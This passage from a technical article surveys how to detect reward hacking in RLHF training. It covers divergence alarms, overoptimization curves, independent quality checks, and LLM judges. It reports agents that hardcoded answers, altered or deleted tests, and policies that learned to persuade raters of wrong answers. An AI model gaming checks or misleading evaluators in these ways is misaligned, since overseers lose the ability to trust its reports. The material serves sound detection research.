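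| Correctness | 1.01 | 310 | about 313 nats |

The policy that learned to solve problems has diverged about eight times as much per response as the one that learned to guess. The order also reverses on Qwen3-1.7B, at about 31 nats for brevity and 95 for correctness. Brevity's ranking therefore seems to depend on dividing by length. A plot of response length would have shown this exploit without any KL measurement.

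The negative-answer results may be more robust. The per-response ranking would still favour correctness if the negative-answer copy averaged more than about 14 tokens on Qwen3-1.7B, or more than about 110 on Qwen3-4B.

Two copies of Qwen3-4B learned mathematics from a reward for correct final answers, yet one drifted almost twice as far from the reference policy as the other (1.01 versus 0.52). This is another reason for caution, because a ratio of 2.8 is not far above that difference.

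Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift does not guarantee agreement with the true reward. Their method assumes that one reward is the main objective and that at least one reward has no shortcut that is rare under the starting model. It requires an extra training run for each reward. Because the auxiliary rewards were artificial, the experiments provide little evidence about subtler flaws, such as a reward model that scores flattery slightly higher. The method ranks rewards against each other, so it does not help someone who has only one reward and one suspicious run.

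### What an alarm does to the probability of hacking

Neither paper gives detection and false-alarm rates for RLHF policies, so the rates here are illustrative. Suppose a divergence alarm goes off in 80% of hacking runs and 30% of clean ones. As a yes-or-no signal, it has an AUROC of 75%, which is within Polynomaly's range. The likelihood ratio for hacking is 0.8/0.3, or 2.67, when the alarm goes off and 0.2/0.7, or 0.29, when it doesn't.

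| Probability of hacking before the test | After an alarm | After no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 1.5% |
| 30% | 53% | 11% |

Out of 1,000 runs, 50 involve hacking, and 40 of these set off the alarm. So do 285 of the 950 clean runs, which means only 40 of the 325 alarms, or 12%, come from hacking. An alarm is therefore a good reason to read some responses, but not to discard the model.

When hacking is rare, false alarms matter more than missed cases. At a shared threshold, the judges that Quan and colleagues tested had false-alarm rates from 2.2% to 35.3%. If half of the transcripts contained hacking, the reported accuracies imply that the judges with the lowest and highest rates caught 89% and 86% of the hacking transcripts, which gives likelihood ratios of about 40 and 2.4. For a transcript with a 5% prior probability of hacking, an alarm from the first judge would raise that probability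 to 68%, while an alarm from the second would raise it to only 11%.

The best way to estimate the prior probability of hacking is to audit earlier runs that used the same reward and training recipe. *SimHack* (2026) shows that the same starting policy can begin hacking at very different times under different recipes. The policy's hacking rate before training is also a poor guide, because a policy that rarely hacks at first may discover an exploit and quickly start using it more often.

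Multiplying the likelihood ratios of two alarms is valid only if the alarms are independent among hacking runs and among clean ones. If they are, two ratios of 2.67 would raise a 30% prior probability of hacking to 75%. In Polynomaly, the mean Jensen–Shannon and mean Hellinger detectors have identical AUROCs on three of the five tasks. Both summarize the same action probabilities, so the second detector adds very little evidence.

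### Why a threshold does not carry over

In Li and colleagues' table, harmless divergence depends heavily on the model and the task. Training Qwen3-4B for correctness produces a divergence of 1.01 nats per token in one mathematics setting but 0.040 in programming. In the same mathematics setting, Qwen3-1.7B diverges by 0.29.

No single threshold classifies all of these cases correctly. A threshold of 0.6 nats per token flags every copy trained on an auxiliary reward, but it also flags a Qwen3-4B copy that was learning to solve mathematics problems correctly. A threshold above 1.01 avoids that false positive but misses three of the four programming exploits. AUROC can be high even when no shared threshold works. Here it is 94%, because a copy trained on an auxiliary reward has the higher divergence in 45 of the 48 possible pairings with a distinct copy trained on correctness.

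The training method also matters, since Gao and colleagues found a gap between reinforcement learning and best-of-n. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 3 to 10 as the healthy range of KL divergence during training. The correctness-trained Qwen3-4B, which had no KL penalty, would be far outside that range at roughly 313 nats per response. A policy inside the range can still be hacking, because 10 nats is enough divergence for frequent exploits.

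Judges that read transcripts have a similar problem. At a fixed threshold, the four strongest judges with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two datasets of multi-turn tool use than on the other datasets. Quan and colleagues caution that these two datasets also differ in length, task and labelling, so tool use may not be the cause of the drop.

A threshold is most useful when it comes from clean runs with the same model, prompts, method and number of steps as the run being judged. If 20 such runs differ only in their random seeds, a further clean run has a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding all of them, so a threshold set at their highest divergence has a false-alarm rate of about 5%. Estimating the detection rate also requires runs known to hack, which one can produce by adding a loophole to the reward. The estimate may be too optimistic if the planted exploit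 is cruder than a natural one.

### Sudden rises and uneven patterns

Comparing a run with its own recent history avoids some of these problems, because the model, task and method stay the same. A jump in divergence from 4 to 9 nats within 50 steps is more informative than a steady climb to 9 over the whole run. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists four causes of a sudden spike: an excessive learning rate, a bad batch, collapse onto one response template, and reward hacking. Hacking is more likely if proxy reward jumps at the same time and stays high, although a newly learned skill could also cause this pattern. An exploit that spreads slowly may produce no spike.

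Pan and colleagues saw abrupt changes mainly when comparing models of different sizes. These changes suggest that finding no hacking in a small model is weak evidence that a larger one will not hack, but they do not show that hacking usually appears suddenly during training.

The spread of divergence across prompts can also expose an exploit that the average misses, such as one confined to a few prompts. In Polynomaly, the range did better than both averages on the two tasks where the reward used the wrong quantity or left one out, and worse on the other three. Those ranges cover moments within simulator runs, so applying the idea to prompts is an extrapolation. It makes sense to check both the average and the few prompts with the highest divergence, comparing each with clean runs on the same prompts.

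The gap between reverse and forward KL is also worth checking. Li and colleagues added a harmless shift to their normal-distribution simulation and reran it with and without the 5% exploit.

| Harmless shift (standard deviations) | Exploit | Reverse KL | Reverse minus forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | No | 0.043 | 0 |
| 0.3 | Yes | 0.745 | 0.65 |
| 2.0 | No | 2.000 | 0 |
| 2.0 | Yes | 2.624 | 0.57 |

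The clean policy with the large shift has a much higher reverse KL than the exploiting policy with the small shift, but the difference between forward and reverse KL identifies both exploits. In real policies, a change in how varied the responses are also makes the two directions differ, so this test could also flag a policy that has merely concentrated on its usual answers.

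## Comparing the training reward with an independent measure of quality

KL divergence doesn't measure quality, so the most direct test for reward hacking adds an independent measure of quality. Evaluators save checkpoints throughout the run, generate answers to the same held-out prompts from each checkpoint, and score the answers with both the proxy reward and a measure not used in training. If the proxy reward keeps rising while the independent measure falls, the policy is probably earning reward without the intended quality.

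Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, trace one such fall to answers that appear in very few comparisons. In their example, answer A has a true reward of 1, and answers B and C have true rewards of 0. The dataset compares A with B 1,000 times but with C only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, C has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison. If it does, the reward model that best fits the data scores C infinitely far above A.

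Suppose instead that the error is finite, and the reward model scores A, B and C as 1, 0 and 3. The reference policy gives these answers 30%, 69.9% and 0.1% of the time. The table shows how the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective changes as the penalty strength $\beta$ decreases.

| Penalty $\beta$ | KL (nats) | Share of answer C | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
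| 1 | 0.14 | 1.3% | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 1/2 | 0.87 | 12% | 1.03 | 0.67 |
| 1/3 | 3.44 | 55% | 2.05 | 0.41 |
| 1/4 | 6.03 | 91% | 2.81 | 0.09 |

At first the policy mostly replaces B with A, which is a real improvement, but later C takes over. The two rewards correlate at 0.98 on the reference policy's answers, so checking the reward model on those answers would have given little warning.

### The founding experiment

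People had seen this pattern before anyone measured it systematically. Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, found that human raters preferred summaries from moderately optimized policies, but that further optimization made the summaries worse. Human ratings are too expensive for mapping whole curves, so Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. Their experiment had four steps:

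1. The 6B gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers kept 10% of the pairs for validation.
2. They trained proxy reward models on these labels, with sizes from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
3. They optimized a 1.2B policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO. Most PPO runs had no KL penalty.
4. They scored the results with both models, after shifting each model's scores so that the reference policy averaged zero.

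Since the gold model had produced every label, its score was the true reward by construction. It first rose and then fell as optimization continued. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$, two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}}-\beta_{\mathrm{bon}}\,d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}-\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\log d).$$

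Here $\alpha$ governs the early gains and $\beta$ the later losses, so this $\beta$ is not the penalty strength. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trial and error, but the best-of-n formula, which they chose using data up to $n=1{,}000$ (about 6 nats), then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$ (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near zero divergence, where its slope is infinite.

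Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, $\alpha-2\beta d=0$, so

$$d^*=\frac{\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}}}{2\beta_{\mathrm{bon}}},\qquad R^*=\frac{\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}}^2}{4\beta_{\mathrm{bon}}}.$$

One caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta=0$, so

$$d^*=e^{\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}/\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}-1},\qquad R^*=\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\,d^*.$$

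In an invented example with $\beta=0.2$ for both methods, $\alpha$ is 1 for best-of-n and 0.6 for reinforcement learning. Best-of-n peaks at $d=2.5$, which is 6.25 nats or about 1,400 draws per prompt. Reinforcement learning peaks at $d=e^2\approx7.4$, which is 54.6 nats.

| KL (nats) | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 6.25 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
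| 25 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 54.6 | out of reach | 1.48 (peak) |

At 25 nats, the formula puts best-of-n back at the reference policy's level, while reinforcement learning is still improving. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning also needed more KL both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimize. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the rewards and peaked at a higher gold reward. Proxy reward is therefore the better horizontal axis for comparing runs that used different methods, provided the runs share a reward model.

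### What moved the peak and what did not

Larger proxies gave higher peaks in gold reward. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ stayed nearly the same across proxy sizes while $\beta$ shrank as proxies grew, so the gold reward also peaked later. More preference data generally helped too, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference.

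Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected. A 6B policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2B policy because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward.

The KL penalty acted like early stopping. It made the gold reward level off sooner, but at any given KL the gold reward was no higher than without the penalty. The penalty did raise the proxy reward at the same KL, which widened the gap between the two. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also point out that drift can increase KL without affecting either reward, and that a tiny, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL.

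Replacing the reward model during training should move the peak as well. If developers retrain it on fresh comparisons $k$ times at equal intervals of $d$, and the coefficients stay the same, the predicted gold reward is

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}-\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\log d+\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\log k).$$

The peak then moves to $k$ times the distance, or $k^2$ times the KL. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction and expect it to fail for large $k$. Someone judging a run should still check whether the reward model changed partway through, because scores from different reward models do not form a single curve.

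### What later work has changed

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of preference data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70B gold reward model and proxies from 0.6B to 4B, trained on $M$ = 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The peak gold reward grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$.

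For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation between peaks and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. With the larger proxies and noise-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better. Growth proportional to $\sqrt M$ or $M$ fitted poorly throughout. The pattern was looser but still visible when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

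The theory behind the formula assumes normally distributed gold rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy within a divergence budget of $K$ nats can then gain at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, more divergence cannot raise this ceiling. Ten times as many comparisons therefore support only about 2.3 more nats. This is useful for deciding how far to trust a reward model, but not as a limit on KL in a reinforcement learning run. Aouad and colleagues tested only selection and reweighting of sampled responses, which use KL much more efficiently, and they used no human labels.

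The rise and fall also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it in models of 1B to 6.9B parameters trained with DPO, IPO and SLiC, which optimize the policy directly on comparisons.

Other results weaken the link between the peak and KL. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) studies training that rewards varied output instead of penalizing KL. At similar KL values, Pythia 2.8B overoptimized severely, while the 1B and 6.9B versions did not immediately collapse. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tests a method that keeps the policy to responses for which the reward model can make valid predictions. The method avoided overoptimization at larger KL divergences than those at which an ordinary KL penalty failed. How far the policy moves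 therefore matters less than whether the reward model's predictions are valid for the responses it moves towards.

### A widening gap, a plateau and a fall

Even a reasonable proxy overstates progress. Suppose the proxy reward $\hat X$ is the gold reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both are normally distributed with mean zero. Selecting responses with a high proxy reward then selects partly for lucky noise, and

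$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid \hat X=\hat x]=\hat x\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the two variances are equal, each additional point of proxy reward adds only half a point of gold reward, so the gap keeps widening, but the gold reward never falls. Gao and colleagues conclude that the falls they observed need another explanation, and attribute them mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the proxy's training data, but stop being better beyond some length.

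The published definitions treat these patterns differently. The examples in the second column come from the three-answer table.

| Pattern as proxy reward rises | Example | Skalse and colleagues | Laidlaw and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward rises more slowly | $\beta$ from 1 to 1/2 | No reversal found | Not hacking |
| True reward stays level | None | No reversal found | Not hacking, if level with or above the reference policy |
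| True reward falls but stays above the reference policy's | $\beta$ from 1/2 to 1/3 | The two policies prove the rewards hackable | Not hacking |
| True reward falls below the reference policy's | $\beta$ from 1/3 to 1/4 | The two policies prove the rewards hackable | Hacking, if the rewards correlate on the reference policy's responses |

The last two patterns are overoptimization. A policy in the third row also does badly by the standard in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, because an earlier checkpoint had less proxy reward and more true reward. The practical response for developers is to go back to that checkpoint, whatever they call the problem.

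None of the patterns shows whether individual responses contain exploits. In the three-answer example, the policy with the highest true reward already gives answer C 12% of the time. A plateau can also hide a growing exploit if the harm it does cancels out real improvements elsewhere.

### Putting a number on overoptimization

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, summarize the two curves in a single number. They fit Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to the gold reward, giving a curve $f$, and to the proxy reward, giving a curve $g$. The degree of overoptimization is the area between the curves divided by the area under the gold curve:

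$$\gamma=\frac{\int|f-g|}{\int f}$$

They measured $\gamma$ for 14 open reward models on 500 mathematics problems, drawing 1,024 responses to each problem. The independent measure was either a strong reward model or the correctness of the answers. Reward models with a low $\gamma$ tended to produce better policies, both under best-of-64 sampling and after PPO training. In the PPO experiments, $\gamma$ explained more than 70% of the variation in performance.

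For judging a single run, $\gamma$ is limited because it measures the gap between the proxy and gold rewards, not the decline in gold reward. If the proxy curve is $g=d$ and the gold curve is $f=d/2$, $\gamma$ is 1 even though the gold reward rises throughout. If instead $g=d(1-0.1d)$ and $f=d(1-0.3d)$, up to the limit of 5.93 nats for 1,024 draws, the gold reward ends 21% below its peak, but integrating over $d$ gives a $\gamma$ of only 0.63. It is better to report the gold reward's peak, its final value and its value for the reference policy alongside $\gamma$. The result also depends on putting both rewards on a comparable scale.

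A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons is easier to measure but less informative. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that reward models with similar accuracy can produce policies of different quality. In Kim and colleagues' tests, scores on a benchmark comparing human solutions with an unaligned GPT-4's answers explained at most 3% of the variation in $\gamma$. One likely reason is the difference in length, since the human solutions averaged 219 tokens and step-by-step machine solutions averaged 407. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls a full RLHF run the gold-standard way to evaluate a reward model, but prohibitively expensive. Someone judging a finished run avoids that expense because the training is already done.

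### Reward models as the independent measure

The independent measure that takes the fewest resources is a second reward model. Lambert shows an example in which developers split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one of them to train the policy. Bai and colleagues (2022) did this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and found that the two models' scores agreed early in training but later diverged.

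Splitting the data exposes errors that depend on which comparisons each half contains, such as the single mistaken comparison that favoured answer C, but not errors that both halves share. If raters tend to prefer long answers, both reward models learn that preference, and both scores rise as the policy pads its responses. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to human preferences. A second reward model is more informative if it has a different base model and was trained on comparisons from different raters.

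The gold reward model can also be wrong. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, the prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 responses, the one with the highest proxy reward was "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. Of 100 responses, it was a description of a tornado, with a gold reward of −0.34. Of 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, with a gold reward of 0.55, so the gold model scored it higher than the right answer. That experiment defines the gold score as the truth, but in a real run the same error would make the policy appear to have improved when it hadn't.

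An ensemble of several reward models averages out some errors. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) studies ensembles as a way to make training safer, but an ensemble can also serve as a check. If each model's errors have a variance of 1 and the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance to 0.6, but no number of models can bring it below 0.5. Disagreement within the ensemble is a warning that the policy has moved to responses the models did not learn to judge. Agreement is weaker evidence that the responses are good, because the models may share a flaw. If the policy was trained on the ensemble's average, that average is the proxy reward and cannot serve as the independent measure.

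### People as the independent measure

Human ratings avoid errors specific to one reward model, but not the mistakes that the model learned from people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether a policy could exploit those mistakes. They trained one 7B model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, with the story available, or ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own tests.

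| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The question-answering models learned to argue more consistently for wrong answers, using invented or selectively chosen evidence. The programs became harder to read but passed more of the evaluators' tests. In one case, an incorrect program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test suite. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the suite but failed the evaluator's first test.

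There are serious doubts about whether ordinary RLHF would have produced these models. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report that the training code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable, and that the reward models never saw the stories at all. Training could therefore reward answers for being persuasive but hardly for being correct.

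They repaired the setup for the general reward model, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%. The shortened text may not fully explain the earlier result. When they shortened the text again but kept the other changes, the policy learned little, but accuracy did not fall as reward rose. They reran only this setting and did not repeat the human study.

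*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They defend their claim by arguing that many developers also shorten inputs and that real raters lack the time to check long documents.

The critique does not change the finding that people approved far more of the wrong answers after training, whatever caused the models to write them. Rising human approval is therefore weak evidence against hacking when raters cannot check the answers properly. It is stronger evidence when raters have more time, the relevant documents and expertise in the subject. Evaluators can test whether raters have become easier to fool by including known wrong answers from both the reference policy and the trained policy.

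### Task outcomes

Some tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing a program that must pass hidden tests, can be scored without human judgment, so the score does not depend on how persuasive a response sounds. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the training reward used only the two simplest tests for each problem, while the full suite averaged 34 per problem. The full suite showed that correctness had barely improved, which human approval did not reveal.

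An outcome measure still fails if it has the same loophole as the training reward. Hidden tests don't catch a program that finds and copies the grader's stored answers, as o3 did in METR's example. A correct final answer can also follow from bad reasoning or come with a useless explanation. Many qualities that RLHF aims for, such as tact, have no outcome to check. For a general chatbot, task outcomes cover only part of the true reward, so a fall in them is more informative than no change.

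### Noise, selection and other reasons for a fall

The result on a single prompt is weak evidence of the trend, as the riddle illustrates, so the comparison needs many prompts, and the same ones for every checkpoint. Suppose the change in the independent score between two checkpoints has a standard deviation of 1 across 400 prompts. The standard error of the mean change is then 0.05, so a drop of 0.05 in the mean score could easily be chance. If the question is about a training method rather than one particular policy, the variation between training runs with different seeds adds further uncertainty.

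Choosing the checkpoint with the highest measured quality exaggerates the fall in quality from that checkpoint to the final one. If 20 checkpoints have equal quality and each measured average has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest will be about 0.09 above the true value on average, so the final checkpoint will seem to have declined although nothing changed. Scoring the chosen checkpoint and the final one again on new prompts corrects this.

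The independent measure also becomes less reliable when it is used repeatedly for selection. A team that uses the second reward model to choose checkpoints, penalty strengths and random seeds is optimizing for it, though more slowly than by training on it. Reserving one set of human ratings or hidden tasks for the final evaluation helps avoid this problem.

A real fall may have a cause other than hacking:

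- **Forgetting.** Training on chat prompts can weaken a skill that those prompts do not exercise, such as arithmetic. The fall then appears mainly on tasks outside the training distribution, and the policy need not have gained any reward from it.
- **Failed training.** If the proxy reward falls too, an unstable run is more likely than an exploit.
- **A faulty evaluation.** Answers that have grown longer may hit a length limit and lose their endings, or the independent reward model may dislike a harmless new style.

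One way to separate hacking from these causes is to draw several responses to each prompt from the trained policy and check whether those with higher proxy rewards score worse on the independent measure. In the three-answer example, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.98 on the reference policy's answers but −0.95 on those of the policy with $\beta=1/4$. Forgetting alone would not normally reverse the correlation on the training prompts. A correlation that weakens without reversing is harder to interpret, because this also happens when all the responses have become similarly good.

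## Inspecting outputs and written reasoning for exploits

Someone has to read the policy's responses to find an exploit, because a falling quality score doesn't show how the policy earned its reward, and a rare exploit may not lower the average score at all.

### Choosing which responses to read

An exploit earns reward, so it should rank near the top by proxy reward among responses to the same prompt. A new exploit should also have a high log-ratio, because the reference policy would seldom have written it. Ranking works best among responses of similar length. The log-ratio does not reveal habits inherited from the reference policy.

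Suppose the policy exploits its reward in 0.5% of responses, and 80% of those fall in the top 5% by proxy reward. Then 8% of the top group are exploits. A random sample of 100 responses from that group would contain about eight exploits, while 100 responses drawn from the full set would probably contain none.

Targeted reading finds exploits but does not show how common they are, so readers also need a random sample. Comparing it with the reference policy's responses to the same prompts shows whether an exploit is new. Small counts can still mislead. Suppose 300 responses from the trained policy contain six exploits and 300 from the reference policy contain one. If both policies had the same exploit rate, seven exploits would split at least this unevenly toward the trained policy about 6% of the time.

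Readers who know that a response has a suspiciously high reward may look harder for faults in it. To prevent this, the evaluator should shuffle the responses from both policies together and hide each one's reward, log-ratio and source policy. Readers need a written rule for what counts as an exploit, and two of them should label some of the same responses to measure how often they disagree. They may still recognize the trained policy if training gave it a distinctive greeting. For code, readers should judge the program before they see the explanation around it, because *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) links such explanations to hacks that language-model judges miss.

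### How many responses to read

If the policy exploits at rate $p$, the chance that $n$ random responses contain no exploit is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean sample leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Finding no exploits in 300 responses puts the upper limit on the exploit rate at about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 responses with no exploits. A single exploit among 300 responses raises the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

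These figures assume that readers recognize every exploit. If they catch only 80%, exploit rates up to 1.24% remain plausible after they find none in 300 responses. The figures also assume that the responses are independent. When an exploit works on only a few prompts, ten responses to each of 30 prompts are much less informative than one response to each of 300. Reading 3,000 long transcripts is rarely practical, so evaluators usually screen the responses with automated tests or a language model and read the ones that are flagged.

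### Hidden tests

For programming tasks, the evaluator can withhold some tests and look for programs that pass the visible ones but fail the hidden ones. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) measured how well this works on 154 hard programming-contest problems. The researchers put each problem in a folder with its tests and the script that runs them, and let the agent read and edit everything in the folder. They held back 30% of the tests, up to ten, without telling the agent.

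Three commercial coding agents attempted every problem: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nine problems had faulty tests, such as ones that accepted only one of several valid answers. The table converts the percentages for the other 145 problems into counts, with the three agents combined.

| Classification | Passed all tests | Passed only the visible tests | Failed visible tests |
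|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate attempt | 258 | 4 | 132 |
| Hardcoded answers or altered the tests | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Heuristic that does not solve the general problem | 3 | 3 | 25 |
| Deleted the test file after passing | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The hidden tests raised nine alarms, four of them on legitimate programs. Across all 154 problems there were 14 alarms, and four were on legitimate programs, of which three were too slow and one missed an unusual case. Each of these four failed only one hidden test. A program that looks up the visible answers should fail most or all of them, so the number of failures is worth recording.

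The hidden tests also caught only two of the five clear hacks and three of the 31 heuristics. Most of the others failed a visible test too, so they looked like ordinary wrong answers. A failed attempt to cheat may not count as reward hacking, since it earns no reward, but it still shows what the policy tries when it is stuck. Three heuristics passed every test because the tests covered too little of the problem.

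Faulty tests made hacking much more common. Codex hardcoded answers on four of the nine problems with faulty tests but on only one of the other 145. An auditor who finds a cluster of exploits should check whether those tasks had an honest solution that the grader would accept.

### Language-model judges

Gabor and colleagues also gave the problem and the final program to a language model and asked whether the program was a hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. They compared seven judges on the 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, which included 12 hacks. On problems with sound tests, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm.

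Every judge made mistakes on the faulty problems. Overall, GPT-5 raised three false alarms and missed two of the 12 hacks, for error rates of about 1% and 17%. With so few hacks, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 48%. It could also be higher than measured, because the researchers reviewed every flagged submission but only spot-checked the rest. A hack that every automated method missed would have counted as legitimate unless a spot check caught it.

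Some of the errors are debatable. In one false alarm, the program calculated the correct result itself and used a list of answers copied from the tests only to match the number of decimal places the grader required. Both missed hacks involved a problem with an incorrect test. The judge had no access to the tests, so a program written to satisfy the incorrect one may have looked like an honest mistake.

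Gabor and colleagues conclude that hidden tests add little to a good judge on these problems. They expect contest programs to be easier to judge than large codebases. They also report that METR had the same miss rate on more complex tasks, but a false-alarm rate of 4.6%. If 1% of responses are hacks, this higher false-alarm rate lowers the probability that a flagged response is a hack from about 45% to about 15%.

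### Whether a judge works on new data

The benchmark RH-Detect tests whether a judge that does well on one dataset also does well on another. Quan and colleagues gave six judges about 5,000 transcripts from six datasets. The four strongest judges with complete results were less accurate on the two datasets of multi-turn tool use. The share of hacks they caught dropped even more than their accuracy, by 25 to 28 percentage points compared with the other datasets. A judge's verdict that an agent's transcript contains no hack is therefore weaker evidence than the judge's overall score suggests.

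Training a judge on labelled examples does not reliably solve this. Quan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on five of the six datasets and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for every dataset. The table shows the AUROC on each held-out dataset.

| Dataset left out of training | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic game in code | 96.9% | 99.9% |
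| Code problems and literary questions | 74.5% | 98.4% |
| Prompts that invite deceptive shortcuts | 97.7% | 98.2% |
| METR's agent transcripts | 88.1% | 93.7% |
| Simulated coding-agent transcripts | 71.6% | 74.2% |
| Short tasks with an exploitable metric in the prompt | 86.9% | 72.9% |

The average rose by 3.6 points, but the trained judge did worse than the untrained one on the last dataset. Some of the trained judge's errors also became much more confident. The change of format was even harder. Judges trained on free-form responses reached 99.7% on other free-form responses but 44.5% on multiple-choice ones, which is worse than guessing.

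A team that relies on a judge should therefore test it on labelled responses from the run in question. The results also allow a correction to the judge's count. If the judge catches a share $s$ of hacks and wrongly flags a share $f$ of clean responses, the share it flags overall is $a=ps+(1-p)f$, so the estimated hacking rate is

$$p=\frac{a-f}{s-f}.$$

Suppose a judge flags 3% of responses, catches 80% of hacks and wrongly flags 2% of clean responses. After correcting for these errors, the estimated hacking rate is 1.3%. If the false-alarm rate is really 3%, the estimate drops to zero. It takes thousands of clean examples to measure the false-alarm rate that precisely. When hacking is rare, it is therefore often quicker to read the flagged responses.

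### Templates and strange text

The exploits of policies trained on human preferences are likely to be habits of style, which a reader may notice only by comparing several responses side by side. These policies seldom leave evidence as obvious as an edited test file.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, trained Llama models of 1B to 405B parameters and Qwen models of 0.6B to 32B on preferences between truthful and deceptive answers. A lie detector based on the model's internal activations selected which answers went to a more careful simulated labeller. After training, GPT-4o rated batches of responses from 0 to 1 on two scales. One covered text artifacts, such as odd punctuation, repeated tokens and nonsense, and the other covered templated structure and repeated openings or closings. The overall score was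 the average of the two.

The Llama models showed mild signs, such as opening with "Certainly" and closing with an offer of more information. Nearly every response from the smallest Qwen model opened with "Unfortunately", continued with "I must inform you" or "I must disclose", and later introduced a contrast with "However". Many of these responses were truthful. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a stylistic shortcut that earned high reward regardless of content.

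That explanation is plausible, but the template alone does not prove it. The policy may have learned the phrasing during supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning, or it may just use more often an opening that the reference policy already favoured. The opening is also a natural way to be truthful in this task, which often required disclosing bad news. Calling the template a hack would require showing that the reward model scores answers with it above equally good answers without it, or that the policy uses it where it makes the answer worse.

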